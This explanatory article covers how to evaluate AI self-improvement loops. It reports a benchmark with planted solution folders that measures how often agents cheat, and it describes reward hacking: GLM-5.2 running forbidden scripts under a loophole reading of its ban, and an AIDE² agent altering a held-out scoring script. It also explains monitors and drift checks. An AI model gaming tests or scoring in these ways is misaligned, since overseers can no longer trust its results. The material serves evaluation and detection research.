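Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, published in August 2026, needs no judge. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni took 89 terminal tasks and gave each an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the grader's tests. File watchers recorded every access. Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions, at a total cost of about $2,500. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent used the planted files.

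| Agent | No warning | Avoid hacks | Avoid an information leak | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

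Specific warnings worked much better than vague ones, and Gemini used the files more often after either general warning than with no warning. The "avoid hacks" column is the most realistic guide for a loop, because a warning can't name an exploit that nobody has discovered. An explicit ban was also open to interpretation. In one task, GLM-5.2 had already run scripts from the folder when it reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading them but not running them.

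The first column probably overstates deliberate cheating. The folder's note describes its contents but does not forbid opening it. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to start again without it. The rates are too low in other respects, because the watchers detect only the planted exploits.

Adding a few tasks of this kind to a loop would give early warning of cheating. Under the "avoid hacks" instruction, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. A sudden rise after an accepted change would suggest that the change encourages shortcuts. A low rate is only weak evidence that agents aren't cheating, because agents that avoid one exploit may use another. On a different benchmark, whose tests contradict the task description, four of these five agents cheated on 78 to 100% of tasks.

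### Why slow drift sets off no jump alarm

Suppose a loop accepts 20 changes, each of which raises the pass rate on a 100-test suite by 1 point and lowers true performance by half a point. In total, the pass rate rises by 20 points and true performance falls by 10. An alarm set to detect a single-step rise of 9.5 points would never go off, and lowering the threshold to 1 point would set it off at every accepted change.

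The alarm fails because it compares each version only with the previous one, so the figure it tracks never shows the accumulated error. Something like this happened in the *PACE* experiments, where greedy acceptance kept one worthless change after another and the smallest model got worse. Reading the transcripts may not help either, because a lucky pass looks the same as any other.

To detect drift, a team has to measure from the start of the run. It can compare the total gain with what selection alone would produce, count acceptances over long stretches, and track how much the gap between two graders' scores has grown since the first version. These checks detect drift slowly and can't prove that the system has become worse. If the results look suspicious, the team should run the next audit ahead of schedule and record the change.

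### Signals and the logs they need

| Signal | What it can reveal | How soon | What it misses | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More acceptances than a null run | Slow drift, fitting to items | After 50 or more proposals | A single large exploit | Real progress |
| Jump of three standard errors | A leak or a flaw affecting many tests | Same round | Drift, small exploits | A real breakthrough |
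| Gain on one benchmark only | A flaw in that benchmark | When the others run | Flaws they share | A real but narrow gain |
| More flips than the incumbent's own rate | Lost abilities, unreliable tests | Same round | Exploits that break nothing | Borderline items |
| Growing gap between unlike graders | A judge that the system has learned to please | Once several hundred answers have two grades | Errors the graders share | A change of style |
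| Transcript monitor | Copied answers, altered tests | First occurrence | Lucky passes, unfamiliar exploits | Honest passes, when cheating is rare |
| Planted exploit | A growing tendency to take shortcuts | Often early in a run | Every other exploit | Harmless curiosity |

These checks require five kinds of record, stored where the proposer can't read them:

1. Every candidate, including rejected ones, with its parent version and the loop's decision.
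2. The result of every attempt at every item, with the output, the random seed and any timeout.
3. The full transcript of each attempt, including commands, files opened and network requests.
4. The versions of the model, grader and test environment, with the date of every repair.
5. Repeated scores for the starting version and the incumbent, which show how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

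## Judging a finished run

Teams usually present the result of a run as a rising curve. Many of these curves plot the best score so far, which can't fall even if every later change makes the system worse. A reader should therefore first check which tasks the scores come from, whether the team also used those tasks to choose which version to keep, and how many candidates it scored on them.

How to judge the curve also depends on the claim it is meant to support. Chen and colleagues separate the claim that the final system is better than the original from claims about the process that produced it. Even a perfectly accurate score for the final system would not show whether the loop succeeded by luck, whether a simpler method would have done as well with fewer resources, or whether the loop got any better at improving the system.

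### How researchers test their loops

Chen and colleagues searched titles and abstracts on arXiv, a preprint server, for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants. They found 173 papers posted by October 17, 2026, most of them from that year. They then excluded surveys, proposals, theory and other papers that did not run and evaluate a loop of their own, which left 114 studies. In 90 of these, the researchers describe their own system as recursively self-improving. The other 24 mention the idea only as motivation.

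Of the 90 studies, 54 (60%) tested the result on tasks that had played no part in selection. Another 27 did so only partly or unclearly. Of these, 14 also used the test tasks to choose something, such as which version to report, 5 used held-out tasks for only part of the main result, and 8 did not explain how the test tasks were kept separate. The other 9 reported no test beyond the loop's own tasks. Only 22% of the studies tested two or more complete reruns on held-out tasks, and 19% ran a null control. Nearly three-quarters described a single run or did not report the number of runs.

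The 60% is probably too high. A language model proposed the codes, and no person reviewed most of them individually. To test their reliability, a human coder independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, one of which Chen and colleagues later excluded. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements between the human and the model without knowing which codes were the human's, and sided with the human in 174. Of the 22 studies of self-described recursive self-improvement in the final sample, 45% used tasks that played no part in selection and 14% checked reruns.

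With only 22 studies, the 95% interval around the 45% runs from about 27% to 65%, so the sample alone can't rule out 60%. But the human-coded studies also differ from the rest of the 114:

| Reported by the study | 29 human-coded studies | Other 85 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks unused for selection | 41% | 64% |
| Two or more checked reruns | 14% | 25% |
| Comparison at equal budget | 34% | 32% |
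| Null control | 28% | 15% |
| Claims broader than the tests | 55% | 19% |

The model seems to have counted separation in too many studies and missed some null controls. Separation is hard to judge because a study can keep a test set apart from the loop and then use it to choose the final version. The first two codings agreed on separation in 67% of the sampled studies and on checked reruns in 97%, so the low figure for reruns is more reliable. These figures count only what the papers report, and a study that reports no check might still have passed it.

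### Why 24 out of 114 is not a failure rate

Chen and colleagues sort the 24 studies whose gains carried over only partly or not at all into four groups:

- In 11, the loop's score and an outside test disagreed about the same systems. A-Evolve-Training, for example, reached record highs on the public leaderboard that its loop used, but the external target did not improve.
- In 5, the outside gain was smaller or did not extend to a different kind of task.
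- In 7, gains reversed in later rounds or did not recur in new runs.
- In 1, from a system called AIDE², an evolved agent had altered a held-out scoring script.

These 24 are 21% of the total, but 64 of the 90 self-described studies publish no pair of scores that could reveal a divergence. Of the 26 that do, 22 report a divergence, a rate of 85%. That figure is just as misleading, because researchers who notice a divergence have a reason to publish both scores, and because it includes gains that shrank but remained large. To measure a failure rate, researchers would need to audit many comparable runs in the same way, whether or not anything looked wrong.

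### Four checks on a process

Each of these checks rules out a different explanation for a rising curve. The last column gives the share of the 90 studies that report each check.

| Check | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reruns | One run was lucky | Whether a simpler method would do as well | 22% |
| Comparison at equal budget | Extra attempts produced the gain | Whether the gain would recur | 37% |
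| Null control | Picking high scores produced the gain | Whether the tests measure the right thing | 19% |
| Earlier and later improvers from the same start | The later improver had an easier system to improve | Whether the advantage holds from other starts | 4 of the 26 that claim a better improver |

### Rerunning the whole loop

A full rerun starts again from the original system and repeats every proposal and decision. Testing one final system several times takes much less compute, but it can't show whether the loop would find an equally good system again.

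*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports complete reruns of two methods that let a web-browsing agent learn from experience. After each task, the agent writes notes for later tasks. Agent Workflow Memory stores the steps of successful attempts, while ReasoningBank stores general lessons from successes and failures. Neither method tests a note before keeping it. The researchers ran each method, and the same agent without memory, three times on each of three benchmarks.

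Results varied more from run to run with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons, and less in 5. On one group of 180 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. The difference between a single run with ReasoningBank and a single run without memory would have a standard error of about 3.9 points, so even a 7-point gain could plausibly be luck. Over the whole benchmark, the average success rate rose from 54.8% to 56.3% with ReasoningBank, a gain too small to distinguish from chance with three runs (p = 0.23).

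A flawed method that passes early by chance can spread, because each note the agent saves affects later tasks. When a map website was slow to load, the agent sometimes estimated distances with a formula for the shortest path over the Earth's surface. Some estimates were close enough to pass, so the agent saved the method and used it again. The earlier the method entered memory, the more often the agent retrieved it.

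On this benchmark, the first tasks happen to be easy, which gives the agent useful early lessons. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points below the agent without memory, a larger problem that reruns in the usual order would have missed. More detailed feedback recovered some of the loss, but ReasoningBank still scored below the agent without memory. Reruns should therefore vary the random seed and whatever will vary in real use, including the order of tasks.

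Chen and colleagues count two reruns as enough in their survey, but two are too few to estimate a typical gain. Suppose three runs gain 2, 5 and 8 points on an audit set. Their average is 5, but a 95% interval based on their spread runs from about −2 to +12. Five runs with the same average and spread would give an interval of about 1 to 9. The team also has to report every run, because choosing the best of five reintroduces the winner's curse.

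### Spending the same budget another way

A loop uses a lot of computation, and an unchanged agent will often do better if allowed several attempts at a task. Comparing the loop with the original agent, given the same amount of computation for repeated attempts, shows whether the loop achieved more than extra attempts would have.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each method had five attempts per task. The improvement loop used them to test five successive versions of one harness shared across all tasks. The two simpler methods kept the original harness, and either chose among five separate answers or revised one answer repeatedly. A fourth method changed the harness separately for each task. The table gives average pass rates over three models, first when the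 methods relied on self-evaluation and then when they received the pass or fail result of each attempt.

| Method | No test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Choose among five answers | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Revise one answer | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Improve one shared harness | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Improve a harness for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

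Even with test results, the shared harness scored only about 2 points above a single attempt with the original harness. At least one of the loop's five attempts succeeded on 79.0% of the tasks. Comparing that with a single original attempt would suggest an 11-point gain, but five attempts with the unchanged harness solved 82.0%.

The right-hand column makes the simpler methods look better than they are. They use the benchmark's own tests to choose a passing answer, which may not exist for a new task, and they need several attempts every time. A better harness could keep helping without those tests or repeated attempts, so it is more important to know whether it works on new tasks.

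Wang and colleagues ran the loop on 45 tasks, chose a harness using 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average pass rate was 63.2% both before and after. Each task counts for almost 3 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small improvement. It also used only one kind of loop for a few rounds, so we don't know what a longer run might achieve.

Games gave a very different result. In the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out unfamiliar rules by playing, and its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people. When each method had 2,000 actions, letting the agent change its harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents started with a well-engineered harness and wrote tools for tasks such as comparing successive screens. The result shows that changing a harness can achieve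 much more than spending the same number of actions with a fixed one. But the changes suited individual games, so it doesn't show that one improved harness would work on all of them. Wang and colleagues attribute the different result on games to their difficulty, unfamiliar rules and detailed feedback.

Researchers should state which budget they matched, because equal numbers of proposals can use very different amounts of text or computing time. A system can also win by costing more per use, as the ordinary loop's agent did in *RRSI*. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the cost of using the product and the cost of the search separately, along with the full cost of failed candidates and human work.

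### Running a loop that should not work

A null control gives the loop the same budget but removes or scrambles the information that makes selection useful. Two versions are useful, and each tests something different.

In the first, the proposer makes changes that should not help, such as rewording an instruction without changing its meaning. Any rise in the selection suite score then estimates the gain from picking high scores. Exact copies of the system would understate the effect of luck, because their results usually differ from the incumbent's on fewer items than the results of real changes do.

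In the second version, the proposer works normally, but the loop accepts changes at random, keeping as many as the real run did. The audit set then shows how much the proposals help without guidance from the tests.

Suppose a real run gains 12 points on its suite and 5 on the audit set. If the run with reworded instructions gains 6 points on the suite, luck could account for about half of the real run's suite gain. If a run that accepts changes at random gains 4 points on the audit set, choosing by score may have added only 1 point there, and most of the audit gain would have come from the proposer's first ideas.

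A full null control can take as much compute as the run itself. The null formula takes little compute and can substitute for the first version, but it gives no information about the second.

Retesting the winners is another inexpensive check, distinct from a null control or a rerun. In *Athanor*, where agents trained a small language model, 19 of the 23 retested candidates had scored too high the first time. The average excess of 0.4 points was small compared with the total gain, but an error that size can decide a comparison with a close competitor. The highest single score in the campaign was 66.9, above the 66.4 of the model developer's own trained version, but the model the agents submitted averaged 66.1.

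There is strong evidence for the larger result, that the final model was much better than the original. A second suite tested the same six abilities with different material, and the agents did not know it existed. The submitted model scored 46.7 on it, compared with 8.7 for the starting model and 48.0 for the developer's version. The researchers had also fixed the rule for choosing the submission before the campaign began.

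It is weaker evidence about what the agents' research contributed. The supplied starter code already reached 36.4 on the main suite with its default settings, which accounts for about 40% of the total gain. The campaign also ran only once, at a cost of about $11,800, so the 23 retests can't show how often four agents would do as well.

### Testing whether the loop became better at improving

Some researchers make the stronger claim that their loop also improves the *improver*, meaning the proposer and the instructions and tools it uses. Larger gains in later rounds do not prove this, because the system being improved also changes between rounds.

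Chen and colleagues give an example. Suppose any improver gains 0.1 from system A and 0.8 from system B. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one will appear far better, although the two are equally good. The solution is to give both improvers identical copies of one system and the same budget, then audit what each produces. Running the same loop more times wouldn't fix the problem.

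MetaRSI (Chen et al.) reports that an updated improver added 7.2 points in such a test, compared with 4.9 for the original. AIDE² reports final scores of 0.780 and 0.782 in a similar comparison, with three runs for each improver, and calls the result inconclusive. Results can also depend on the model. An improver that had revised itself helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5.

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report a related comparison, and 22 of those favour the researchers' own method. But only four use identical starting systems and matched budgets. Others compare a loop whose improver can change with one whose improver stays fixed. That tests whether allowing changes helps over a whole run, but the two improvers are soon working on different systems. In SwarmRSI, the inherited research notes also brought parts of earlier solutions into the new tasks, so the two sides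 did not start equally.

Most teams want a better product and make no claim about a better improver, so they can skip this check.

### Current results on hidden tests

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or speeding up a model, that test how well agents can improve AI systems when they can't see the final test. Each agent starts with a working baseline and has up to 12 hours on one H100 graphics chip, or the equivalent. It can run a validation script any number of times, but its score comes from a hidden test in a clean environment.

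A score of 0 matches the baseline and 100 is the theoretical best. If the baseline solves 11% of the problems and the agent solves 74%, the agent has closed 71% of the gap and scores 71. Results worse than the baseline get negative scores. The benchmark averages three independent attempts at every task, so an agent can't benefit from reporting only its best one.

The strongest of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On tasks about the first stage of training a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%. The leading agents therefore make real but uneven improvements on hidden tests. Yi and Gosai's announcement doesn't give the corresponding validation scores, so these figures can't show how much the agents' own measurements overstated their progress.

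The benchmark has protections besides the hidden test. Before accepting a task, the team checks that an unchanged submission comes back as invalid and reruns the baseline to measure its normal variation. It also has agents attack the grader and fixes any flaw they exploit.

Results on other benchmarks look better, partly because they are measured against different baselines. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat human-built reference systems on all six engineering tasks, although six of the eleven agents scored zero on one of those tasks. A system can beat a human-built reference and still be far from the theoretical best. *RSIGym* (2026) reports that agents with $500 per run improved a base model in 29 of 30 combinations of agent and benchmark. A base model has had little training in following instructions, so it has much more room for improvement than a mature product.

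A finished run can improve on one measure without improving on others. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents trained assistants and then spent three days developing them further with access to people's votes. Eight agents improved their assistants' human ratings, but ratings, benchmark scores and safety did not consistently rise together. The agents often used their own narrow tests to choose which version to keep.

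None of these results shows that an improved system is better at making the next improvement. *RSI-Env* (2026) points out that the updated systems in RSIGym's reported experiments do not take over later rounds of research. *RSI-Env* adds that step in its own environment.

### A checklist for reading a result

1. **What does the curve plot?** If it shows the best score so far, ask for the score of every version and the total number of candidates, including those from abandoned runs.
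2. **Did any of the reported tasks help choose a version, a setting or a run?** If so, compare the gain with what selection alone would produce on a suite of that size. Treat an unclear answer as a yes.
3. **How large is the gain over the starting version on separate tasks, and how wide is its interval?** The audit set has to be large enough to detect a difference that matters.
4. **Could the final grader share the selection grader's mistakes?** Ask for a comparison with executable checks or expert judgements, using answers from the final system.
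5. **How many complete runs did the team make, and does it report all of them?** After a single run, it can claim that it produced a better system, but not that the method reliably does so.
6. **What would the same budget have achieved without the loop?** Extra attempts with the original system are the first comparison to request, followed by the cost of using each version.
7. **What did a null control gain?** This matters most when the team scored many candidates on a small suite. If there was no control, use the null formula as a rough guide.
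8. **Does the claim concern a better improver?** If it does, look for a test in which both improvers started from identical systems with equal budgets.
9. **What did people change during the run?** Repairs to the tests, new instructions for the proposer and decisions to restart can all contribute to the result, so the report should list them.
10. **How far do the tested tasks resemble the intended use?** A gain on short coding problems supports a claim about short coding problems, and anything broader needs its own test.
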